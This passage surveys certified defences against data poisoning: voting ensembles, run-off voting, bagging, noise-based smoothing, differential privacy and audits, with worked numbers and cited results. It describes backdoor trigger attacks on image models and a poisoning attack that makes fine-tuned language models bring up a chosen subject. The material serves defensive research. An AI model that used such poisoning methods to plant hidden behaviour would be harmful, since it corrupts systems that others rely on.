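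Mohgaonkar and colleagues add this information in a method called EnsembleCert. For each base model and each class, they certify how many label flips it takes to make the model vote for that class. They then look for the set of vote changes that alters the outcome with the fewest total label flips.

Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and the winner also wins ties. The attacker has to change four votes, so the standard radius is 3. Suppose also that the eight models that voted for the winner each take a different number of flips to switch: at least 10 for the first, 20 for the second, and so on up to 80. Changing the four votes that take the fewest flips requires at least 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100 flips, so the radius in flips is 99.

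With many classes, the number of possible vote changes grows exponentially. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that they only need to find, for each rival class, the smallest attack that puts it ahead of the original winner. They can ignore whether a third class ends up ahead of both, because an attack no larger could have made that third class overtake the winner. This turns the search into a knapsack problem that a computer can solve quickly.

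On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this method withstood up to 26.5% more label flips at the median than 1,000 parts with the standard count, which treats one flip as the loss of a whole model. The base models were infinitely wide networks, for which exact certificates exist. The result suggests that extreme partitioning partly compensates for a weak proof, because certifying hundreds of flips under the standard count requires training many hundreds of models.

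With ordinary networks, the gain depends on how tightly one can certify each base model. Ooi's *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning* combines voting with Abstract Gradient Training on half-moons data. With 20 models and a budget of 5 changes, the certified share of the input space rose from 85% to 99%. But partitioning also loosens the interval bounds, because each model trains on a smaller part of the data. In another test, with 50,000 examples and a budget of 20, a single interval-certified model covered 93% of the space, five models covered 87% and ten covered 82%.

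Attacks also suggest that real ensembles withstand more poisoning than their certificates guarantee. Wang and Feizi attacked a 16-model vote, whose certificate covers at most eight changes. They put a black square in the centre of randomly chosen ImageNet training images and changed their labels to a target class. With 32 poisoned images and a 16 × 16 square, the trigger worked 70% of the time on a single network and 23% of the time on the vote. With 1,281 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, the rates were 67% and 0.35%.

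Dividing 1,281 poisoned images among 16 parts leaves about 80 in each. The poisoned share of each part is the same as in the full training set, but 80 examples seem to be too few for a network to learn such a subtle trigger. The attack was simple and spread its poison evenly, so this result does not measure the slack in the bound. An attacker who knew the hash function could concentrate all the poison in nine parts, enough for a majority.

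### Overlapping parts and run-off votes

Finite Aggregation, introduced in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), can also tighten the count without certifying the base models. It divides the data into k × d small parts and sends each part to d of k × d models. Each model still trains on 1/k of the data, and each example still reaches 1/k of the models. The count can be tighter because each example now affects a known group of d models, and the attacker gains nothing from any that already vote for the runner-up.

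For each part, the proof adds up how much the attacker could narrow the gap by controlling its d models:

- 2 for each model that votes for the winner
- 1 for each model that votes for some third class
- 0 for each model that already votes for the runner-up

The prediction withstands r insertions or deletions if the r largest totals together do not exceed the gap.

The improvement is usually modest, because the attacker can choose to poison the parts that change the vote most. With d = 16, for example, the earlier vote of 140 to 60 becomes 2,240 to 960 among 3,200 models, a gap of 1,280. If the votes fall at random, about 11 of the 3,200 parts feed 16 models that all vote for the winner, and poisoning any one of these parts can narrow the gap by 32. About 73 others feed 15 such models, and poisoning one of them can narrow it by 30. The radius therefore rises only from 40 to about 41.

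Wang and colleagues raised certified accuracy by up to 3.1 points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on traffic signs. Accuracy on clean data stayed the same, but training took d times as long.

Run-off voting makes better use of votes for losing classes. *Run-Off Election* (2023), by Rezaei and colleagues, adds a second round in which every model votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. Suppose 51 models give cat 21 votes, dog 16 and other classes 14. Switching three votes from cat to dog puts dog ahead, so the certified radius under ordinary voting is 2. If 11 of the other 14 models prefer cat to dog, cat wins the run-off 32 to 19, and the attacker must switch seven votes to reverse that result.

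The certificate also has to cover two other attacks. The attacker can push cat out of the run-off, which requires two classes to overtake it in the first round, or bring a different opponent into the run-off and help it beat cat there. The radius is one less than the fewest changes that any of the attacks needs. If the 14 other votes are spread over seven classes with two votes each, both of these attacks need at least seven changes, so the radius is 6. If a single class holds all 14, five changes are enough to push cat out of the run-off, so the radius is at most 4.

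Run-off voting needs no extra training. Ooi compared it with other variants on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and a budget of ten insertions or deletions:

| Method | Models trained | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voting | 50 | 46.3% |
| Finite Aggregation | 800 | 48.2% |
| Run-off voting | 50 | 49.0% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 800 | 50.7% |
| 16 models per part, averaged, with run-off | 800 | 52.8% |

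The last method, also from Rezaei and colleagues, trains 16 models on each part with different random seeds and averages their outputs before the vote. This reduces the random variation from training, and it helped more than using overlapping parts with the same number of models.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts correctly with a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that an attacker can reduce any learner trained on N examples to guessing by inserting and deleting, on average, at most a constant times N/n examples.

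Intuitively, if one in every n examples is poisoned, a typical sample of n examples contains some poison. If a task needs 100 clean examples and the dataset has 50,000, the lethal dose would be on the order of 500.

Voting comes close to this limit. A developer can divide the data into N/n parts of n examples each. If 90% of the base models are right and the rest agree on one wrong class, the lead is 80% of the votes and the radius is 0.4 × N/n. If the conjecture is true, no defence can beat voting with the most data-efficient learner by more than a constant factor.

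Wang and colleagues analyse three kinds of task:

- **Naming groups.** The learner can already sort inputs perfectly into k groups and has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes about k clean examples, and poisoning a share of order 1/k defeats any learner.
- **Memorising.** There are m possible inputs with unrelated labels, so only earlier copies of an input give any information about it. The learner needs about m examples, and a poisoned share of order 1/m is enough.
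- **Round clouds.** Each of k classes is a Gaussian cloud of the same size and shape. The learner needs at least of order k/Δ examples, and a poisoned share of order Δ/k is enough. Δ lies between 0 and 1 and increases with how much closer the test point is to its own class centre than to the next.

The proofs exclude learners that ignore the data, since one that always gave the right answer by luck would be immune to poison.

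For naming groups and memorising, the two quantities match, because a few times k or m examples are also enough to learn the task. For the clouds, the proof gives only a minimum for n. The conjecture would also require that on the order of k/Δ examples be enough, since otherwise N/n is smaller than the size of the attack the paper constructs.

Noisy labels break the simple relation between N/n and the number of changes an attacker needs. Consider a task with a single input and two labels, where the correct label appears 55% of the time. The majority label among n ≈ 165 examples is correct with 90% probability, so for N = 100,000, N/n is about 600. But the clean data contains about 55,000 correct and 45,000 wrong labels. To reduce a majority rule to guessing, an attacker has to make about 5,000 changes on average, for example 10,000 in half of all cases and none in the rest. That is about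 eight times N/n. If the correct label appears only 51% of the time, the factor is about 40, and it keeps growing as the labels get noisier, so no single constant relates the two quantities for all tasks.

Voting still works well here. If each example formed its own part, the vote would be about 55,000 to 45,000 and the radius about 5,000, which is half of what it takes to force a tie. The best ensemble for such a task has many models that are barely better than chance, so parts of size n would be much too large.

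The conjecture suggests looking for base models that learn from less data, and this worked in the paper's experiments. Wang and colleagues used stronger data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of each image). Base models then reached the same accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on traffic signs. This let the developer split the data into more parts, which roughly doubled the tolerated number of changes on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs, at similar certified accuracy.

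Wang and colleagues also examined an apparent counterexample from earlier tests, in which nearest-neighbour classifiers withstood much more poison than voting when low clean accuracy was acceptable. Those classifiers compared images by hand-designed features. When the researchers built base models on the same features, voting became about as robust, so the earlier advantage came from the features and not from a better defence.

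Wang and Feizi's later rule for choosing k uses the same ratio, N/n. Their experiments support it as a guide to how many parts a dataset can be split into before accuracy collapses, but this does not show whether the conjecture holds.

### Certifying a whole test set at once

Certifying predictions one at a time also loosens voting certificates, because it effectively lets the attacker corrupt different base models for each test input. Ooi illustrates this with three models and three images. Each model misclassifies a different image, so each image gets two correct votes and one wrong vote. An attacker who controls one model can overturn any image on which that model votes correctly, so none of the three images can be certified on its own. But whichever model the attacker picks, the image it already misclassified keeps its two correct votes, so the true worst-case accuracy is 33% rather than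 the 0% obtained by certifying each image separately.

A collective certificate finds the set of models whose corruption overturns the most predictions at once. Chen and colleagues wrote this as an integer program for voting ensembles. On the two-class Electricity dataset, with 20 models and a budget of one insertion or deletion, certifying each prediction separately bounded the number of changed predictions at 142 out of 10,000. The collective certificate lowered this bound to 85.

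On CIFAR-10 with 50 models and a budget of five, the certified number of unchanged predictions rose from 7,268 to 7,854, so 21% fewer predictions could change. The benefit generally shrinks as the budget grows. An attacker who can corrupt many models has more combinations to choose from, and one of them probably overturns most of the vulnerable predictions at once.

The exact calculation is NP-hard, so Chen and colleagues split the test set into groups, solve each group separately and add up the damage. The resulting bound is valid but looser, because the attacker can again use a different attack for each group. Splitting can still give a better bound in practice. On CIFAR-10, the solver ran out of time on the full problem and certified 7,428 predictions, 426 fewer than with groups.

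Ooi extends collective certificates to Finite Aggregation and run-off voting and reports larger gains. The "best variant" below trains 16 models per part and uses run-off voting.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary voting, one by one | Ordinary voting, jointly | Best variant, one by one | Best variant, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 changes | 46.3% | 54.3% | 52.8% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 changes | 19.5% | 24.0% | 27.4% | 33.9% |
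| Traffic signs, 20 changes | 51.2% | 54.0% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| MNIST, 300 changes | 77.2% | 80.9% | 81.3% | 83.8% |

Larger groups gave tighter results. For ordinary voting on CIFAR-10 with ten changes, certified accuracy rose from 50.5% with groups of 100 images to 54.3% with groups of 400.

These gains should be treated with some caution. On CIFAR-10 with ten changes, Ooi's improvement for ordinary voting is 8.0 points, while Chen and colleagues found 4.1 points in nearly the same setting. Larger groups may explain the difference, but the optimisation problem in Ooi's thesis does not record which class each model votes for. Taken literally, it counts every corrupted model as a lost vote on every image, which would give no gain, so the code must use information the formula omits. Until someone checks this, the smaller gains are the safer guide.

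Ghitu and Wicker extend collective certificates to text generation. They treat each word choice as a classification with its own vote, and certify a group of inputs against one shared poisoning budget.

A collective certificate gives no advantage against an attacker who cares about a single prediction, such as one loan decision, so the right calculation is to certify that prediction by itself.

### Voting, smoothing and interval bounds on MNIST

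Sosnin and colleagues (2025) compared three methods on MNIST with flipped labels: voting, Abstract Gradient Training and Rosenfeld's randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the labels. Voting certified more than Abstract Gradient Training at every number of flips they tried. Abstract Gradient Training could beat smoothing only when the number of flips was small.

The voting results come from Levine and Feizi's version for label attacks, with 3,000 base models. It was 93.9% accurate without an attack, and half of its predictions on test images were certified correct with 645 label flips. Smoothing, which works only for linear classifiers, was less than 60% accurate, and most of its predictions were not certified correct with 200 flips.

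Voting also takes much more computation and memory. Sosnin and colleagues estimate that training the 3,000 models takes about 20 hours, at 0.4 minutes each, while Abstract Gradient Training computed its bounds for a single model in a few seconds. At Levine and Feizi's own timing of 0.16 minutes per model, training would take 8 hours, plus the time to learn the image features. A developer can shorten the wait by training many models in parallel, but still has to store all 3,000 and run them for every prediction.

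The comparison is between complete systems, so it does not isolate the quality of the proofs. Abstract Gradient Training used a smaller network, and Sosnin and colleagues first compressed each image to 32 numbers because interval bounds are weak for problems with ten classes. The voting models used features a neural network had learned from all the unlabelled images. The certificates also cover different things, since Abstract Gradient Training certifies a single model from a nearly ordinary training run, while voting certifies the ensemble but not a single model trained on the same data.

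## Random sampling, added noise and differential privacy

Partitioning limits an attacker's influence through a fixed rule about which model trains on which example. A developer can also use randomness to get a similar limit, by randomly sampling the training data, adding noise to it, or adding noise during training. Training on a dataset then produces a distribution of possible models instead of a single one, and the defended classifier returns the label that these models predict most often.

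If the randomness is strong enough, clean and poisoned data produce distributions that largely overlap. Let q be the largest amount by which the probability of any outcome can differ between the two, which statisticians call the total variation distance. An attacker can take at most q from the winning label's probability and add at most q to the runner-up's, so the prediction is safe if

winner's probability − runner-up's probability > 2q

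Bagging, noise and differential privacy differ mainly in how they limit q, or some more detailed measure of the same overlap.

### Bagging

Bagging trains each base model on a bag, a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed that this old technique provides a certificate of robustness to data poisoning.

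Suppose each bag consists of 100 draws and the attacker has replaced 0.1% of the examples. One draw misses the poison with probability 0.999, so a whole bag is clean with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905. A clean bag is identical to the one the same draws would produce from the original dataset, so training on either gives the same result. Only the other 9.5% of bags can produce different votes, so q = 0.095 and a lead of just over 19 percentage points is enough to certify the prediction.

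At 1% poisoning, a bag is clean with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366. Then q = 0.634, and the required lead is 127 points, which is impossible. For a prediction that wins by 80% to 15% on the data at hand, the limits are:

| Poisoned share | Clean bags | Winner keeps at least | Runner-up gets at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 70.5% | 24.5% |
| 1% | 36.6% | 16.6% | 78.4% |

Even a unanimous vote cannot be certified once half of the bags may contain poisoned examples. With 100 draws per bag, this happens when 0.69% of the training set is poisoned, or about 414 of the 60,000 MNIST images. Smaller bags raise this limit, but leave each model with less training data. With 30 draws per bag and 1% poisoning, 74% of the bags are still clean and a lead of 52 percentage points is enough for a certificate, but each model has to learn ten digits from 30 images. On MNIST, Jia and colleagues certified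 91.1% of the test images against an attacker who changes, deletes or inserts 100 training examples.

Jia and colleagues prove that their threshold is tight if nothing is known about the learning algorithm. The worst case in the table would occur with a learner that detected poisoned examples and voted for the runner-up whenever its bag contained one. But at 1% poisoning, a bag that contains any poison has on average 1.6 poisoned examples and more than 98 good ones. An ordinary network trained on such a bag would often give the same answer as it would without the poison, but the certificate counts every such bag as a vote for the runner-up.

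Estimating the vote also loosens the bound somewhat. There are far too many possible bags to train a model on each, so the developer trains models on a sample of them and calculates a confidence limit for each label's probability. Rose and Oprea divide their total error allowance of 0.001 among all test images and classes. With 10,000 test images and ten classes, each limit can have only a one in 100 million chance of being wrong. If 600 of 1,000 models vote for a label, the developer can then claim a probability of only about 51%, or about 57% if 6,000 of 10,000 do.

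The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can't foresee the random draws. Suppose the developer draws 1,000 bags of 100 images each from a set of 60,000. The average image appears in 1.7 bags, but the most frequently drawn image appears in nine or ten, and an attacker who knew the draws would poison that one. Chen and colleagues replace the random draws with a deterministic hash rule, which controls how many bags any one example can appear in.

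### Noise on the whole dataset

Researchers first used randomised smoothing to defend against test-time attacks. The method makes many noisy copies of an input, classifies each one, and takes the most common label. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, pointed out that the mathematics works for any function, including one that takes a training set, trains a model and classifies a test point. They describe their classifier as the first with a certificate for individual predictions against any type of poisoning.

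Their own defence flips training labels at random. Retraining a neural network for thousands of noisy label sets was too expensive, so, as Rosenfeld explains, they fixed the image features in advance and fitted a linear classifier by least squares. For a given test point, its output is just a weighted sum of the training labels:

output = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … , with label 1 if the sum is at least ½

The weights α don't depend on the labels, and the noise flips each label independently. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent random numbers, therefore gives an upper limit on the probability that the sum ends up on the wrong side of ½. This means the method needs no sampling, and its certificates hold with certainty. However, the Chernoff bound overestimates that probability, which makes the certificates looser still.

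RAB, by Maurice Weber and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to the features of every training example and to the test input. The overlap between two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ depends only on the distance between their centres, divided by σ. Here the centres are whole datasets. If the attacker moves n images by a Euclidean distance of ε each, the squared distances add up to nε², so the poisoned dataset lies at a distance of

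ε√n

from the clean one. A label that wins with probability p over all other labels combined is safe up to a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.9 this is 1.28σ.

So with ε = 1 and 100 poisoned images, the distance is 10 and σ must be at least 7.8. With 10,000 poisoned images, σ must be at least 78. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no one could recognise a digit under either amount of noise. The developer could instead keep σ small and hope for near-unanimous votes, but Φ⁻¹(p) grows very slowly. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.9999 less than triples the certified distance, from 1.28σ to 3.72σ, which allows about eight times as many poisoned images.

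BagFlip, by Yuhao Zhang and colleagues, was an early attempt to combine sampling with noise. It draws random bags of training examples, then randomly changes feature values and labels within them. It treats the label as one more feature, with the same possible values and the same noise. Rose and Oprea note that it therefore can't certify against label changes when pixels are black and white but there are ten classes.

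### Sampling and noise together

Rose and Oprea's framework allows any combination of sampling, feature noise, label noise and noise on the test input. It uses f-divergences to measure the overlap between a clean distribution P and a poisoned distribution P′. An f-divergence is the average under P of f(P′/P), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as P′/P moves away from 1.

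The most useful family here is the hockey-stick divergences. For a number β of at least 1, the divergence D is the smallest value for which every outcome satisfies

probability under P′ ≤ β × probability under P + D

With β = 1 this gives q. Higher values of β matter when the vote is nearly unanimous. If q = 0.3, the limit from q alone allows a runner-up's probability to rise from 0.1% to 30.1%, whereas a small D at β = 10 could limit it to a few per cent. The certifier searches for the worst probabilities of the winner, the runner-up and all other labels that satisfy every such limit, and certifies the prediction if the winner still leads. With exact divergences for all β, no method that uses only the vote shares can certify more.

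To calculate the limits, Rose and Oprea group the possible bags by s, the number of poisoned examples they contain. Under Gaussian noise, a bag with s poisoned examples lies at most ε√s from its clean counterpart. They then compute the divergence for each s and average the results, weighting each by the probability of drawing s poisoned examples.

Take the bagging example that failed, with 100 draws and 1% poisoning, and limit how far the attacker can move each example. With β = 1 only, the averages are:

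| Permitted change ε, relative to the noise σ | q | Lead required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 30 points |
| 1 | 0.29 | 58 points |
| 2 | 0.48 | 96 points |
| 4 | 0.62 | impossible |
| Unlimited (plain bagging) | 0.63 | impossible |

The noise allows certification at a poisoning rate where bagging alone can't certify anything, but only while ε is at most about twice σ. Beyond that, one poisoned example stands out from the noise, and limiting ε hardly helps. In Rose and Oprea's MNIST experiments, σ was 0.5, so the limits ε = 1 and ε = 2 correspond to the rows where ε/σ is 2 and 4. This helps explain why ε = 2 brought almost no gain over plain bagging. A distance of 2 is a small change to an image, equivalent to turning four black pixels white.

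More noise would extend the range, but it would make the base models less accurate and their votes less decisive. For large ε, Rose and Oprea recommend no feature noise at all. They also say they don't understand the trade-off between sampling and noise very well.

#### The comparison with RAB

In Rose and Oprea's backdoor experiments on MNIST, the attacker could move each poisoned training image and the test image by a distance of up to 1, without changing labels. On MNIST-17, which contains only the digits 1 and 7, they trained 10,000 small networks, each on a noisy bag of 100 images. Their certified accuracy was still over 45% with 2% of the training set poisoned, while RAB certified essentially nothing when more than 0.5% was poisoned.

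The square-root rule accounts for most of this difference. Two per cent of the 13,007 training images is 260, which puts the poisoned dataset at a distance of about 16 from the clean one. A bag of 100 contains two poisoned images on average, which gives a distance of about 1.4. Sampling also limits RAB's certificate. Even if all 10,000 models agree, the confidence limit for the winner's probability is about 99.8%, which gives a certified distance of just under 3σ. With σ = 1, the higher of the two noise levels tested, this covers at most seven poisoned images and a trigger in the test image.

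The comparison is somewhat unfair, because RAB's certificate was designed for a different attacker, one who can spread a given total change over the whole training set in any way. But it does show that RAB is a poor choice when only a small share of the data is open to attack.

#### Which noise helps

Gaussian noise usually worked best for features. Uniform noise was competitive only when the attack was limited in the sum of all pixel changes and poisoning was below about 1.2%. In the same setting, Laplace noise was slightly better than Gaussian noise at about 1.5% poisoning and above. Without an attack, plain bagging always had the highest accuracy.

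Label noise helped only on the tasks with two classes. An image remains recognisable when all of its hundreds of pixels are noisy, but its single label is all the model has to learn the class from. Noise also does little to hide a flipped label. Rose and Oprea kept each label with probability 0.9. With two classes, a correct label is then still correct after noise 90% of the time, and a flipped label becomes correct 10% of the time. The total variation distance between these two distributions is 0.8, so the noise removes only a fifth of the attacker's influence while making one label in ten wrong. With ten classes it removes about a ninth. On MNIST-17, which is easy enough to learn from bad labels, strong feature and label noise still certified some predictions with 3.5% of the training set poisoned.

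#### Where the remaining slack is

Averaging over groups of bags gives an exact result only if the examples in the bag can be identified from the noisy data. Plain bagging meets this condition when all examples are different. With noise, the calculation in effect assumes that the learner has a list of the drawn examples, which real learners don't have. Rose and Oprea reproduce BagFlip's certificates exactly and show that they contain the same slack, so models defended by BagFlip may be more robust than their certificates guarantee.

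More important, the method uses no information about the learner or the dataset except the votes. Rose and Oprea suggest that future certificates could use known properties of the learner, such as a limit on how sharply its output changes with the data. They also hope for formulas that avoid training thousands of models, since their own ensembles had 10,000 models on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10.

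### Denoising before training

If noise makes the training images hard to learn from, the developer can try to remove it before training. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) adds Gaussian noise to every training image, cleans the images with an existing diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise), and trains on the result. The certificate still holds because the denoiser receives only the noisy images. If noise has made a clean and a poisoned dataset hard to tell apart, no later processing can make them easier to tell apart. The denoiser itself must be free of poison.

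Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models this way in 1.7 days on one GPU, at 15 seconds per model. Accuracy without an attack ranged from 92% at the lowest noise level to 58% at the highest.

Denoising makes the models more accurate, but the certified distance for the whole dataset is still σΦ⁻¹(p), which is 0.58 when σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99. If an attacker alters 1% of the images (500) by equal amounts, the certificate covers a change of only 0.026 to each.

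The defence did much better than this against actual attacks. In one test, the developer fine-tuned an existing model on poisoned images, and an attack called Bullseye Polytope succeeded every time. After denoising with σ = 0.1, it succeeded 4% of the time, and accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. For models trained from scratch, Hong and colleagues report attack success rates of 2% to 16%. A single training run on denoised data was often enough to stop the attacks, although it provides no certificate.

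### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single person from the output of a computation. The same limit restricts how much a single poisoned record can change that output. A randomised training method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

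In differential privacy, a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Researchers use the same letter for the limit on feature changes, which is unrelated.

The definition covers one record. For k poisoned records, one can go from the clean dataset to the poisoned one in k steps and change one record at a time. Each step multiplies a probability by at most e^ε, so all k steps multiply it by at most

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

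By the same argument in reverse, no probability can fall below e^(−kε) times its original value. S can be the set of all models that give a given test point a particular label, so these limits apply to predictions.

Suppose ε = 0.5, and the trained model gives the correct label with probability 0.9 and one other label with probability 0.1.

| Poisoned records | Correct label, at least | Other label, at most |
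|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.546 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 0.331 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 0.448 |

Comparing the two columns certifies the prediction for at most two poisoned records, which is slightly loose. The two probabilities add up to 1, so if the other label has at most 0.448 with three poisoned records, the correct one has at least 0.552 and the prediction is still safe. With four, the upper bound on the other label is 0.739 and the certificate fails.

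Either way, the radius is tiny, and a more confident model hardly improves it. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius from the column comparison rises only from two records to four, because it depends on the logarithm of the odds. The certificate protects the most probable label over many training runs. A developer who trains one private model and deploys it has a weaker guarantee: two poisoned records can raise the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to at most 27%.

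*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) applies the same reasoning to an attacker who wants to minimise the average of some quantity, such as the distance between the trained model and a model of the attacker's choice. If the quantity is never negative, k poisoned records can reduce its average to no less than e^(−kε) times the clean value. Cutting the average by a factor of τ therefore takes at least ln(τ)/ε records. With ε = 0.1, the attacker needs at least 7 records to halve the average and at least 24 to cut it tenfold.

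Many practical methods satisfy only a weaker definition, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. For these methods, Ma and colleagues' limit reaches zero at some finite number of records and provides no guarantee beyond that number.

Ma and colleagues also attacked private linear models, but achieved far less than the theoretical limit allows. In one test with ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to steer a classifier trained on 317 points towards a target. The average cost was 3.43 with ten points altered and 1.20 with all 317 altered. The limit for 317 changes allows the cost to fall by a factor of about 60 trillion. Ma and colleagues suggest that the gap exists either because the limit is based only on the privacy property and doesn't account for how the learner works, or because their attacks were too weak. The gap narrowed when they raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5 with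 100 altered points. For costs that can't be negative, the limit is practically zero throughout that range, so the gap can only have narrowed because the attacks became more effective.

### Better accounting for groups of records

DP-SGD is the usual way to train neural networks privately. Each step includes each record with a small probability, scales down any gradient whose length exceeds a clipping limit, sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise. The privacy analysis must combine the privacy loss from thousands of these steps, and much of the looseness in early certificates came from this calculation.

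A single pair of values for ε and δ describes the overlap between two distributions only crudely, and scaling it up to cover k records makes the description less accurate. Shijie Liu and colleagues published an improved analysis for groups of records in 2023. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues argue in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) that this analysis fails to account for how the effect on a training step grows with the number of poisoned records, so a certificate based on it can overstate robustness.

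Saxena and colleagues use the whole privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. The profile contains the same information as Rose and Oprea's hockey-stick divergences, with β = e^ε. A computer can combine the profiles of thousands of steps numerically. Saxena and colleagues also treat each mix of additions and removals as a separate case, so 100 changes give 101 cases, from all additions to all removals. Each case gives a better guarantee than a single profile that takes the worst δ from all of them at each ε, because no actual attack has the worst δ at every ε.

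In their CIFAR-10 settings, each of the 50,000 images has a probability of 0.00256 of entering a step, so a batch contains 128 images on average. The noise has a standard deviation of three times the clipping limit, and training makes eight passes through the data, or 3,125 steps. Saxena and colleagues observe that with so much noise, each step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise. One added record then shifts the average gradient sum by up to 0.00256 times the clipping limit, which is 0.00085 standard deviations of the noise. The effect grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 0.048 standard deviations after all 3,125.

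With k records, the shift is 0.048k. A prediction with probability 0.9 is safe if the shift is below 1.28, which allows 26 added or removed records. Summarising the same training run in the customary way, with δ = 0.00001, gives ε ≈ 0.15, and the factor e^(kε) then certifies only 10 records. Choosing ε and δ better raises this to about 25, so nearly all of the loss in this example comes from fixing δ too low.

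The square root also means that training four times as long only halves the radius, to 13, whereas interval bounds can widen exponentially over the same number of steps. DP-SGD's bound grows more slowly because the added noise masks the attacker's influence, but the noise also masks much of the training signal. The network has about 11 million parameters, so the noise in one step has a typical length of about 10,000 times the clipping limit, while the sum of 128 clipped gradients is at most 128 times the limit. Training still works because the noise changes direction at each step and the gradients tend to agree. Saxena and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, and the certificate doesn't cover poison in the ImageNet data.

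The developer again has to train many models to estimate the probabilities. But the certificate is easy to extend to backdoor triggers by adding noise to the test input, because the noise's profile can be combined with the others. Adding noise to the test input also works for an ensemble trained on separate partitions. If the attacker can corrupt 10 of 100 base models, the poison can affect at most 10% of the votes, and the usual smoothing bound limits the trigger's effect on the other 90%.

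### Privacy audits

A privacy audit tests such a guarantee by finding a lower bound on ε. The auditor picks two datasets that differ in one record, trains many models on each, and tries to tell from a model which dataset produced it. Suppose the auditor's test gives a positive result for 30% of the models trained with the record and 10% of those trained without it. Leaving δ aside, the ratio of these rates can't exceed e^ε, so the true ε must be at least ln 3, or about 1.1. If the proof gives ε = 4, it allows a ratio of up to about 55. The gap between 1.1 and 4 is due to slack in the proof, a weak test or a poor choice of datasets.

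The bound is exact for some datasets. Consider a program that counts the suspicious records in its data, adds Laplace noise, and rejects an application if the result exceeds a threshold. With noise of scale 1/ε, the count is ε-differentially private. Let ε = 0.5 again, and set the threshold so that the program rejects with probability 0.1. Each added suspicious record multiplies this probability by exactly e^0.5, up to 0.448 with three. A fourth raises it to 0.66, which makes rejection the more likely decision. The certificate for three records therefore has no slack, and an auditor with enough samples would measure an ε very close to 0.5.

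DP-SGD also has worst cases of this kind. Saxena and colleagues' certificate is tight when nothing else is known about the learner, so some pair of datasets and some rule for turning models into predictions reach the bound. This happens only if every poisoned record pushes the parameters in the same direction, by the full length that clipping permits, in every step that includes it, and the prediction depends on movement in exactly that direction.

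Ordinary data rarely behave like this. Once a network fits an example, its gradient is usually small, and the gradients of different examples point in different directions. Sosnin and colleagues cite audits from 2022 that found gaps between what attackers achieve and what differential privacy guarantees, and a 2024 audit with a similar result for private prediction, where the developer adds noise to a model's answers instead of its training. That noise has to be large enough for the worst possible dataset, even if changing a record would barely affect the model at hand. Sosnin and colleagues therefore use interval bounds to prove how stable a prediction is on the actual dataset, which lets the developer add less noise for the same privacy guarantee.

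## Known attacks: telling a loose bound from a fragile model

A privacy audit compares a proved limit with a measured effect. Researchers can do the same for poisoning by comparing certificates with known attacks. The true worst case lies between the certified bound and the damage those attacks cause, so neither a failed certification nor a failed attack shows whether an attacker can poison the model.

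Suppose a certificate covers 300 of 1,000 test images, and the best known attack changes the predictions for 50 of the others. The remaining 650 are undecided. Counting all 700 uncertified images as open to attack would put the damage at fourteen times what has been demonstrated.

Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 20 language models on separate parts of a set of human preferences (pairs of answers, each marked with the one people preferred) and had the models vote on each word. They then altered 10% of the data using an existing attack designed to make a model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. A vote among 20 models can be certified against at most ten changes, so the certificate guarantees nothing when this much data is altered. The attack still mostly failed against the vote. In the case where it worked best against a single model, it succeeded 48.9% of the time against that model and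 5.7% of the time against the vote. An attacker who designed the poison for the vote might do better, so the true worst case could be far above 5.7%.

### Attacks on images and linear classifiers

Published attack success rates are a poor guide to the damage in ordinary systems, because they depend heavily on how the victim trains the model. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) repeated four attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, averaging over 100 trials with randomly chosen models and images. In settings close to those of the original papers, the attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials. With data augmentation, which is standard practice, one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. A third attack's rate fell from 69% to as little as 18% when the victim used a more common type of network. All four attacks also became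 weaker under a tighter limit on pixel changes. Some of the original attacks had distorted images enough for a human reviewer to notice.

This does little to narrow the gap between attacks and certificates. It shows that four attacks do less damage to ordinary training than their papers suggest, but the worst case covers every attack, including those designed for a victim who uses augmentation. Wang and colleagues make this point in their Finite Aggregation paper and add that existing attacks still succeed in many settings.

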